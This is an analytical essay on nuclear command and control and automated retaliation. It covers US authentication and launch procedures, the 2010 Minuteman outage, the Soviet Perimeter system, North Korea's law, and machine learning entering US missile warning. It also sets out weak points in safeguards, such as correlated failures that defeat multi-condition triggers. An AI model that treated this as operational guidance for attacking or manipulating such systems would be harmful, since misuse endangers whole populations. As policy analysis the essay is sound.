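In the American procedure, an officer in the war room confirms the president's identity by reading out a challenge, which the president answers with the matching characters from a card. The card does not unlock any weapons. The war room staff then write a short emergency action message containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and a code that unlocks the missiles.

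Authentication makes it very hard to forge an order by guessing, so stolen codes are a more realistic danger. In a hypothetical system where each order carries an eight-character code of letters and digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possible codes. A forger who sent a million guesses would have about one chance in 2.8 million of success.

The message is short partly because some links are slow. Very-low-frequency radio, for instance, reaches submerged submarines but carries little more than text. The military sends the same order by landline, satellite, several kinds of radio and relay aircraft, since an attacker would try to cut these links early. If an attack had an even chance of cutting each of five channels, and the losses were independent, all five would fail about 3% of the time. If one fault could cut several channels, as happened at the relay station in 1961, losing all five would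 be more likely.

The two officers on duty in each underground Minuteman launch control centre compare a launch order with sealed codes from a safe that neither can open alone. They then enter the unlock code, which they do not have until the order arrives. They must turn their launch switches together, and one person cannot reach all the switches. Five centres share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch normally requires commands, known as votes, from two of them. The missiles then fire without further human action.

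The two-vote rule helps with both halves of "always/never". If each crew has a 20% chance of being unable to act during an attack, the chance that fewer than two of the five can vote is 0.7%. If each crew also has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an unauthorised launch, the chance that two do so together is about one in 100 billion, even before counting the protection from crews not having the unlock code. Both figures assume that the crews act independently, but crews that received the same convincing forgery would probably all accept it.

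The Soviet command system had a safeguard that the American system lacks. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Pavel Podvig edited, explains that the Soviet leader could issue a launch order only after the early warning system had generated a "missile attack" signal. Normally, satellites would detect the launches and radars would confirm them. The leader's preliminary command connected the command links, and the launch order followed with its own authentication and release codes. To strike first, the leader and the minister of defence had to order officers at the General Staff's command post to generate the warning signal manually. The leader therefore could not start a nuclear war alone, whereas an American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

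This arrangement made the warning system part of the launch controls. It was a sensible check on a rash leader, but a false alarm that appeared on both kinds of sensor would have removed a safeguard just as it frightened the people in charge. The chapter presents its evidence with caution because very little about the Russian command system is public.

### Fifty missiles out of contact, October 2010

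Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American ICBM force at the time. The missiles belonged to the 319th Missile Squadron, which had five launch control centres, each normally responsible for ten missiles.

Computers in the centres regularly query each missile to check its condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the queries fell out of sync that morning and jammed the network, like 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. Crews saw error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010).

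A silo with that status cannot communicate with its crew, and its security monitoring is also affected, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010). The Air Force therefore sent troops to inspect the sites. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reported that they found no damage and no evidence of sabotage. Officials also notified President Obama, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

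The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. They switched control of all 50 missiles to one centre and soon reconnected all but one of the centres to the network. Technicians kept the last one offline to study it.

Early press reports blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied. Its investigators suspected a circuit board at one of the control centres. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, a spokesman for the command that runs the ICBMs, said "it could be the part, it could be the way that it was installed", according to the Associated Press' *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*. Teams from Wyoming and from Hill Air Force Base in Utah set out to reproduce the fault. Air Force experts thought that similar faults had occurred at the other two ICBM bases in the late 1990s, which would mean the weakness had survived for about a decade.

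Thomas said that the squadron's wartime capability was never significantly affected, because backup systems could have fired the missiles. He may well be right, but nobody activated the backups because the country was not on high alert, so the incident did not test them. If the backups had not worked, a 45-minute outage would have lasted longer than the 30-minute flight of a Russian ICBM.

This was a failure on the "always" side. The missiles stayed locked, and officials said there was no danger of an unauthorised launch. The five centres exist partly so that others can take over if one is lost, but a fault in any one could disrupt the network they all shared. Each extra centre therefore also adds a place where such a fault can start. If each centre had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of jamming the network, for example, a squadron with five would have a jam about once every 200 years.

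The same fault would have been much harder to interpret in a crisis. Officers who lost contact with 50 missiles would have had to consider whether an enemy had cut the cables, much as Strategic Air Command did when its lines failed in 1961.

### How Perimeter works

Soviet planners worried about a more serious loss of contact, in which an attack killed the leadership or kept its orders from reaching the missiles. In the early 1970s, they feared that an enemy could jam their communications, according to Missilery.info. They commissioned a rocket that would carry a powerful radio transmitter and broadcast launch orders in flight. Flight tests began in 1979, and the system built around the rocket, Perimeter, entered service in January 1985. Western writers often call it Dead Hand.

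By most accounts, Perimeter is normally switched off. We can reconstruct how it works from the chapter in Podvig's book and from descriptions by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop it.

In a crisis, the supreme commander authorises a central or reserve command post to retaliate if he can no longer give the order himself. He would probably do this when he issued the preliminary command. Equipment then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

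If the sensors register explosions, the equipment checks the communication links to the General Staff. If the links still work and no further signs of attack appear for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. If the links have failed, authority to launch passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker.

The crew can then launch the command rockets, which transmit the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal directly or through relay stations. Missiles in silos can launch as soon as they receive it, without action by their crews. So even if people control the rockets, Perimeter bypasses the many crews who would otherwise have to carry out the order.

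### Whether a person must act

Bruce Blair brought the system to wide Western attention in 1993, when The New York Times reported his description of it. He said the system was automated and that officials would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected an attack on Moscow and contact with the top commanders broke off, the system would send the signal to the rockets. By 2007 Blair was describing the retaliation as "semi-automatic".

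In *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, the American journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. He says Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and concluded that it was crazy. Yarynich also says that authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

The chapter in Podvig's book gives the clearest explanation of why accounts of Perimeter differ. Under the original plan, once someone activated the system, it would launch its rockets unless it received an order to stop within a certain time. The planners later rejected this mode because they might have been unable to stop the system. By all indications, they never deployed this mode, and a person has to order the rockets to launch.

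| Account | Who or what launches the command rockets |
|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | The system, once officials have switched it on and its conditions are met |
| Blair, 2007 | "Semi-automatic" retaliation |
| Yarynich | The duty crew, who receive authority when the links fail |
| Hoffman | Three duty officers, who decide for themselves |
| Podvig's book | A person at a central or reserve command post |

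Some former insiders have contradicted this account. General Varfolomey Korobushin, once a deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all the missiles automatically. A year later Viktor Surikov, a senior official at a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed such a system but that the military had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in a Russian newspaper that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, summarises Timoshenko's article and later Russian statements.

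A human crew seems the more likely arrangement, but the accounts that support it are not independent. The chapter in Podvig's book takes most of its information on Russian command and control from Blair and Yarynich, and Hoffman also drew on Yarynich, so much depends on Yarynich, a well-placed witness. General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff official, gave some separate support in 1992, when he said the Soviets had thought automatic triggers too dangerous. Nobody has published the crew's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officers are supposed to weigh the evidence or simply carry out an order the leader has already given.

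Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Timoshenko wrote that Russia took it off duty in June 1995, but the chapter, published several years later, describes a version in use with newer rockets. He may have meant that an older model was retired. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it was functioning and "even improved", though he did not explain how it was activated or what sensors it used.

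### When several conditions fail together

Perimeter's crew can act only if the leader has given advance authority, there are signs of nuclear explosions, and contact with the leadership has been lost. Requiring all three conditions is a weaker safeguard if one event could satisfy several of them.

Suppose the leader switches the system on during a crisis, and that while it is on, the sensors have a one-in-1,000 chance of falsely detecting an explosion. Suppose also that the links have a one-in-100 chance of being down at that moment. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both occurring together is one in 100,000. If one in ten of the events that cause a false detection also cuts the links, the chance rises to about one in 10,000. If every such event cuts the links, the chance is one in 1,000, and the communications test adds no protection.

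Using several types of sensor rules out some natural causes. An earthquake can shake seismic sensors and break cables, but it does not produce the radiation of a nuclear explosion. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 caused a flash, a seismic signal and a pressure wave that broke windows across the region, but it would not have set off a radiation detector.

A single nuclear explosion in Moscow could meet every published condition, whether it came from a terrorist bomb, an accident with a Russian weapon or a limited strike by any nuclear-armed country. The sensors would have correctly detected a nuclear explosion, and the links to the leadership might really be dead. But it would be wrong to conclude that the United States had launched a massive attack, and none of the conditions tests who was responsible.

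The leader's advance authority is also a less independent check than it looks, because he would give it in a crisis, when jamming, cyberattacks or conventional strikes would be most likely to cut the communications links. The duty crew provides a further check only if it has information that the sensors lack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov's crew could compare the computer's report with a visual picture, but officers sealed in a bunker with their communications down might have nothing to compare with the sensor data.

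Extra conditions also make the system more likely to fail after a real attack. If each of the three conditions had a 90% chance of being met when it should be, and the failures were independent, all three would be met only 73% of the time. Relaxing the conditions would raise that figure but also make an accidental launch more likely.

### Whether it would help leaders to wait

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning might fear dying before he could confirm it, leaving nobody able to order retaliation. With Perimeter, he could switch it on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and he could switch it off.

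A 2009 Wired article, quoted at length in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, describes this as a way for the Soviets "to deter themselves". Alexander Zheleznyakov, another source for the article, said the aim was to "cool down all these hotheads". The argument resembles the American proposal to "decide under attack", except that the duty crew would make the final decision if the leader was dead.

But Perimeter protects the launch order, not the missiles. Yesin said that by the time it was activated, Russia could fire only the few missiles that had survived the first strike. A leader who mainly feared losing his silos would still have a reason to launch on warning. A system like Perimeter does more to reduce the pressure to launch early for a country whose submarines and mobile launchers can survive an attack.

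The restraint may also have had another cause. According to Podvig, Soviet procedure in 1983 was already to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, and Perimeter did not enter service until 1985. The system may have made that policy easier to keep, but no public record shows that a leader ever switched it on during a crisis or held back from launching because of it.

The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, so the system could do little to deter an American attack. It could still encourage restraint by reassuring the Soviet leaders who knew about it. A leader who wanted such a system to deter an enemy would have to reveal it, and might then find it harder to switch off in a crisis without appearing to back down.

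### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea has openly threatened automatic retaliation. Its September 2022 nuclear law reaffirmed that Kim Jong Un alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but added that if an attack endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) interprets this as a warning against a "decapitation" strike on the leadership, which American and South Korean forces had simulated in exercises.

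"Automatically" may refer to authority delegated to a person under standing orders rather than to a machine. The analyst Ankit Panda thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim was killed, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a system like Perimeter.

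The law's condition is much looser than Perimeter's. It requires only that an attack places command and control "in danger", not a nuclear explosion or a confirmed loss of contact with the leader. A conventional air strike on a headquarters could meet that condition, and perhaps a cyberattack could too. During a war, North Korean officers might also mistake an attack on ordinary military communications for an attempt to kill Kim.

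Davenport points out that the legislature is largely symbolic and that the law is unlikely to constrain the government if it wants to change policy. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that North Korea has since amended its constitution to strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, and published the text in November 2026. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) adds that the revisions codify command-and-control protocols, and that the country has practised authenticating orders in simulated nuclear strikes. Neither source describes a new provision for automatic launch.

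### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own automatic retaliation system. They proposed considering "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave too little time to respond. An enemy might then believe it could destroy the American command system before the president gave an order.

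Few specialists support automating the decision to launch, even among those who favour more use of artificial intelligence (AI) elsewhere in nuclear command and control. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, but they also wrote that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". They wanted an accountable person to make the moral judgement. The US government also committed to keeping a human in the loop in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

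Other critics focus on technical failure. An intruder might manipulate an automated system, or it might respond to a false alarm, and it could act before anyone had time to correct the mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the lack of real data on nuclear war, already a problem for warning software, would affect this system too.

The system's danger would depend heavily on what triggers it. If it waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with every authorised leader, it would share Perimeter's weaknesses, but it could not launch on a warning alone. A system that launched on warning would have no people to catch false alarms, as they did in 1979 and 1980. Lowther and McGiffin's worry about short flight times creates pressure for launch on warning, the more dangerous design, because a system that waits for explosions cannot save the missiles they destroy.

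The United States can also prepare for the president's death without automating the launch. Successors can take over the president's authority, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in some circumstances, Schwartz and Horowitz note. A commander could misuse that authority, but the decision would remain with a person who can consider information that a programmer did not anticipate. American submarines could also retaliate later. Supporters of an automated system therefore need to show both that warning times are getting shorter and that an enemy could defeat these arrangements.

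### Whether automated threats are more believable

A government might also automate a launch to make a threat more convincing. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. A leader who has handed the decision to a machine can claim that he can no longer back down. Theorists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

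The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO attacked his forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack. This version also said that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

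The first two experiments showed each participating member of the public one version, chosen at random. The third showed Members of Parliament (MPs) both versions in random order, to get more information from a small sample. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Russia's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

| Participants | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Willingness to cross the red line | Estimated chance of accidental use |
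|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation; strong opposition was 20%, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

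The evidence that automation makes the threat more credible comes from the public, not from the MPs, whose views are closer to those of the people who would make the decision. The first experiment may have exaggerated the effect by telling participants that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". Schwartz and Horowitz removed that wording from the later experiments. In the second experiment, automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer significantly changed willingness to cross the red line.

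MPs showed the opposite pattern. Automation made them less willing to cross the line, even though they thought a nuclear response about equally likely in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to back down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The difference of nine percentage points is also only about ten or eleven people in a sample of 117.

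Making a nuclear threat explicit may matter more than automating it. In the 2025 version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, the MPs also read a vaguer threat that did not mention a nuclear response. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 3.6 points compared with the vaguer threat. Automation added another 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

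Schwartz and Horowitz write more confidently in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This fairly describes the first experiment but leaves out the differences among the three experiments. Schwartz and Horowitz are right that a government might find automated threats tempting, and they stress that this is no reason to adopt them. Russia has not made the public commitment to human control that the United States, Britain, France and China have each made in some form.

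A real government would also struggle to prove that its threat was automatic. The participants had intelligence reports confirming that the machine was on, but a real adversary might suspect a secret override, and letting foreign inspectors examine the software could reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The scenario also involved a threat made to protect an invasion, so it did not test whether people would believe a threat of automatic retaliation after a nuclear attack. Such retaliation is the purpose of Perimeter, and many people would find the threat credible even without a machine.

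## Where machine learning is in use or planned, country by country

The software behind the Cold War's false alarms was rule-based. The United States is now adding machine learning to its nuclear command and control system, mainly in missile warning, where it sorts and combines sensor data before an officer sees it. The United States is the only country whose programmes outsiders can name with any confidence.

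Writers disagree about how much AI nuclear systems contain, partly because they define it differently. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count rule-based software as AI, so by their definition nuclear command has used it for decades. They classify the software that identifies a launch and its path as rule-based AI, and say that human operators validate its results. This section covers only programmes that use machine learning, or probably do. It labels them "in service" if operators have accepted them, "in development" if someone is building them, "proposed" if a government has only asked for them, and "inferred" if analysts deduce them from general statements.

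### Removing false missile tracks

The clearest American example is the False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning program. Sodders reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are mistaken tracks on an operator's screen, and very few go any further.

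The two figures probably count different things. If 6,500 were the total, only about five events a month would be real, but Hayes cites an account in which one base detects six to 20 launches in an uneventful shift.

Northrop Grumman developed the program for the SBIRS warning satellites, on a total budget of $5.4 million. It learns from logs of past events how real and false tracks differ in dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. At the Space Force's ratio, that would leave operators with about 240 false tracks for each real event.

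The second result would be more reassuring if more of the 100,000 tracks were real, but the Space Force's announcement does not give that number. If the sample had the usual ratio, it contained about 83 real tracks. A program that wrongly discarded 3.5% of real missiles would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 83. With 10,000 real tracks, the same reasoning would rule out an error rate above about 0.03%. Both figures apply only to missiles like those in the logs.

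Accounts also differ on what happens to a track the program rejects. The Space Force wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that the program hides them. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the program would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. Hiding tracks would save operators more work than labeling them, but the program could then discard a real missile without anyone having the chance to catch the mistake.

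The Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. No public announcement confirms that this happened. In November 2026, Agahi described it only as software that Northrop had been developing in 2024. It therefore belongs under "in development", although it may well be in use.

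### The new ground system

In a larger programme that has gone further, the Space Force is replacing the ground software that processes satellite warning data with Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). The 11th Space Warning Squadron, in Colorado, accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote this software, says it has "AI/ML throughout the stack". The company also says FORGE makes the warning system much more sensitive, so that it detects stealthier threats sooner and tracks them for longer.

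Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command both confirm the acceptance, but neither announcement mentions machine learning. The contractor knows what it built but has a product to promote, and its phrase doesn't show which steps use a learned model. Machine learning might clean up the image, identify missiles in it, or both.

The squadron uses FORGE at a centre that deals with regional missile events and technical intelligence. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron carries out the round-the-clock warning mission on which the country relies. FORGE is due to support that mission by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. As of late 2026, machine learning is probably in use for regional missile warning and a few months from use in the main nuclear warning mission.

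FORGE already processes SBIRS data. It also took data from the older Defense Support Program satellites, but the Space Force has now retired the last two (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). FORGE's managers plan to add ground-based sensors such as the Upgraded Early Warning Radars, so the software can match a satellite detection with a radar track. That should improve tracking, but it would make the two kinds of sensor less independent unless the radars also kept a separate route to the command posts. It is unclear from the published plans whether they would.

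Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which is why he favors using machine learning to remove them. One learned program may therefore produce false tracks that another has to remove, and an engineer who tested each alone could miss errors that arise when they run together.

### Combining many sources

Writers on nuclear AI mention Pathfinder, NORAD's data-fusion software, more often than any other programme. Mishra and Reiner say it can combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, and present it as an aid to detecting incoming nuclear weapons. In *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*, Host quotes an Air Force spokesman who said that Pathfinder takes in raw radar data, fuses it and uses machine learning.

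Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Pathfinder grew out of an effort to deal with airborne threats. A single feed can produce 400 to 500 million records a day, and the software learns which airborne activity is normal. It also examines radar returns that older systems discard as clutter. NORAD's commander illustrated the need for Pathfinder with the case of a gyrocopter that flew into the centre of Washington in 2015 without any single system fully detecting it. *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (Air Force Times, 2021) reports that NORAD later ran that day's data through Pathfinder. Replaying a known incident can show that the data contained evidence of it, but not how many harmless objects the software would flag on other days.

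Pathfinder is relevant to nuclear warning because bombers and cruise missiles can carry nuclear weapons, but no public evidence shows that it processes the satellite and radar data used to warn of ballistic missiles. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reports that Central Command used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones. Pathfinder's current role at NORAD is less clear because US Northern Command, which shares a commander with NORAD, has been moving to the Maven Smart System, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*.

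The most ambitious plan has made the least progress. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". It would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, and display the result within five seconds of receiving the data, or preferably two. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it as a missile defence project, and the published part of the request does not mention nuclear command.

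Two of the requirements would matter a great deal if the software were ever connected to nuclear warning. First, the software must continuously update its models of how foreign weapons perform. Warning software relies on such models, so a bad update could cause later identification errors. Second, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires alerts for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". An automated workflow might be reasonable for aiming an interceptor within seconds, but in nuclear warning it could breach the American promise to keep a person in the loop. The request also includes useful safeguards, such as confidence scores, a record of where each piece of data came from, and documents that let the government evaluate the models.

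### Networks, maintenance and Strategic Command's plans

Cybersecurity is the only use of machine learning inside nuclear command that specialists identify as still progressing. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions it without naming a programme. A learned model could flag unusual network traffic, a common civilian use. Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, told senators that the security of nuclear command networks had improved greatly over two years, helped by dedicated funding. His answer, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, did not mention AI.

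Mistakes in this use are easier to tolerate than mistakes in missile warning if the model only flags suspicious connections. If it could also cut them off, a false alarm might block a real warning or launch order.

Mishra and Reiner list predicting equipment failures among the jobs that AI already does in nuclear systems, but they do not name a missile. Its use in maintaining Minuteman III is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, because the Air Force has to keep the 1970s weapon working until a replacement arrives. A wrong prediction could waste a technician's time or leave a failing part in place, but it could not by itself create a false warning. The lack of data is a harder problem, because the force has about 400 missiles in service and unusual faults, such as the one that disrupted 50 of them in 2010, leave few examples to learn from.

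In Strategic Command's 2025 posture statement, its annual report to Congress, General Cotton said more about planned uses of AI than current ones. He promised that AI would speed up human decisions, asked for more data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". His reference to a gap suggests that machine learning was not yet common in the systems he ran.

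His successor, Correll, also spoke about AI at Strategic Command's 2026 symposium, where he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the tasks that accompany nuclear modernisation, as Salem reports in *STRATCOM*. He had also told the Senate that "non-traditional" sensors should contribute to missile warning over the long term. More sensors would strengthen the case for using machine learning to combine their data, because people cannot compare hundreds of feeds unaided.

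### Already integrated, or a low priority?

In *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, Sylvia Mishra says that AI is already used in sensors and early warning components that feed nuclear command. She calls its integration "an unavoidable reality". Scharre and Depp wrote a year later that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They think the department gives higher priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

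These judgements mostly concern different things. Mishra describes what the wider system contains, including rule-based software and sensors that also serve other purposes, while Scharre and Depp describe what the Pentagon is focusing on. A department can acquire nuclear AI through other programmes without making it a priority.

Machine learning can reach nuclear warning without anyone starting a nuclear AI project. For example, the Space Force is buying FORGE to handle more satellites and faster missiles, and it will serve regional warfare and missile defence as well as nuclear warning. The division of responsibilities between commands encourages this. According to the Senate committee's questions to Correll, US Space Command is responsible for the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the data, while Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the warning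 system as a whole.

There is still disagreement about whether integration is speeding up. Mishra and Reiner conclude that it is, noting that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, whereas Strategic Command was openly asking for it by 2025. This is good evidence that officials have become more willing to talk about AI, but weaker evidence that the equipment has changed. Mishra and Reiner also rely on general descriptions of the technology for some of their examples. For instance, they cite a guide to open-source tools, not a military programme, when they write that computer vision monitors mobile launchers and submarines.

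Scharre and Depp's view better fits the known nuclear-specific work, which is small and mostly unnamed. But "low priority" is little reassurance, because software introduced as a routine upgrade may get less scrutiny than a project with "nuclear" in its name.

### The other eight nuclear-armed states

**Russia.** No official source describes machine learning in Russian warning or launch systems. Analysts often mention Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It would have to navigate for long periods without contact, which suggests extensive automation, but conventional navigation software might be enough. Perimeter predates modern machine learning, and no solid public evidence supports claims that Russia has since added AI to it.

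**China.** Chinese military writers treat "intelligentised" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI, as a goal, and Chinese researchers have published work on machine learning for missile guidance and target recognition. These publications don't show what China's nuclear forces use. Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, argued in a 2018 article, *Fear of false negatives*, that Chinese experts worry especially about failing to detect an attack. Such a worry might lead a government to make a learned warning system more sensitive and accept more false alarms, but no public evidence shows that China has done so.

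**Britain and France.** Neither country has announced a machine-learning programme for nuclear command. Britain receives American missile warnings and hosts an American-built radar, so changes to American software could affect what British leaders see even if Britain changes nothing itself. France created a military AI agency in 2024 but has not described a nuclear role for it.

**India and Pakistan** are both developing military AI, but neither has disclosed using it in nuclear command. Missiles could travel between them in a few minutes, so they have a stronger motive than most to speed up warning. That makes such systems worth watching for, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

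**Israel.** Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it publishes nothing about how it controls them. Its use of AI to find targets in Gaza shows that its forces have the skills to use such software and will rely on it in war, but not whether they use it in nuclear command.

**North Korea.** State media have shown Kim Jong Un inspecting attack drones that they describe as using AI. In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim found North Korean work on machine learning for war games and nuclear reactor safety, neither of which involves nuclear command.

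| Country | Item | Status in late 2026 | Link to nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pathfinder data fusion | In service; present role at NORAD unclear | Warning of aircraft and cruise missiles |
| United States | FORGE for regional warning | In service; machine learning reported only by the contractor | Uses the same satellites as nuclear warning |
| United States | FORGE for the main warning mission | In development; due by early 2027 | Direct |
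| United States | False-track reduction | In development; planned 2025 start unconfirmed | Direct |
| United States | Strategic Command's decision tools | In development | Direct |
| United States | Cybersecurity of nuclear networks | In development; no programme named | Direct |
| United States | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Proposed | None stated |
| United States | Prediction of Minuteman III faults | Inferred | Missile maintenance |
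| Russia | Learned navigation for Poseidon | Inferred | Delivery of a weapon, not command |
| China | Learned missile recognition in warning systems | Inferred from published research | Possible |
| Britain | American warnings processed with machine learning | Inferred | Through shared warning data |
| France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Nothing specific on public record | – | – |

An empty row is weak evidence that a country has no such programme. The American entries come mostly from press offices, contractors and congressional hearings, and most of the other states have no comparable sources that discuss nuclear systems as openly.

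### What governments have promised

Governments have disclosed more about what they will not automate than about what they have automated. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for "critical" actions. Cotton repeated that promise in the 2025 posture statement, after the change of administration that January, and added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

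In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in adopting similar wording in a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. "Involvement" is looser than "in the loop", since a person who supervises a machine is involved even if the machine can act without approval. Britain's defence AI policy of the same year promises human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI in its strategic systems. That wording openly allows for AI elsewhere in those systems.

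The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi is the only one of these commitments that includes China, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. It may have been fairly easy to reach, because neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section names the functioning of weapons, the validation of orders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. It does not mention the analysis of warnings. Although it is law, it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should", and it sets no penalty.

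| Commitment | Analysis of warnings | Decision to use weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "Critical" actions only | Assumes that the president decides | "Critical" actions only |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "Critical" actions only | Assumes that governments decide | "Critical" actions only |
| British defence AI policy, 2022 | Not specified | Yes | Under human political control; steps not specified |
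| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, US law, 2024 | Not mentioned | Assumes that the president decides | Yes, including validation of orders |

Efforts to bring in more countries have had mixed results. The United States included the broader wording in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that other countries joined that November. About 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a non-binding document with similar wording at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable national pledge about AI, although North Korean law reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to Kim.

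No foreign government can verify any of these promises. Inspectors could watch an officer approve a warning, but they could not tell how much the officer relied on the software. A programmer could also change the software after the inspectors left. Mishra adds that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on how to test the robustness of algorithms in sensitive systems.

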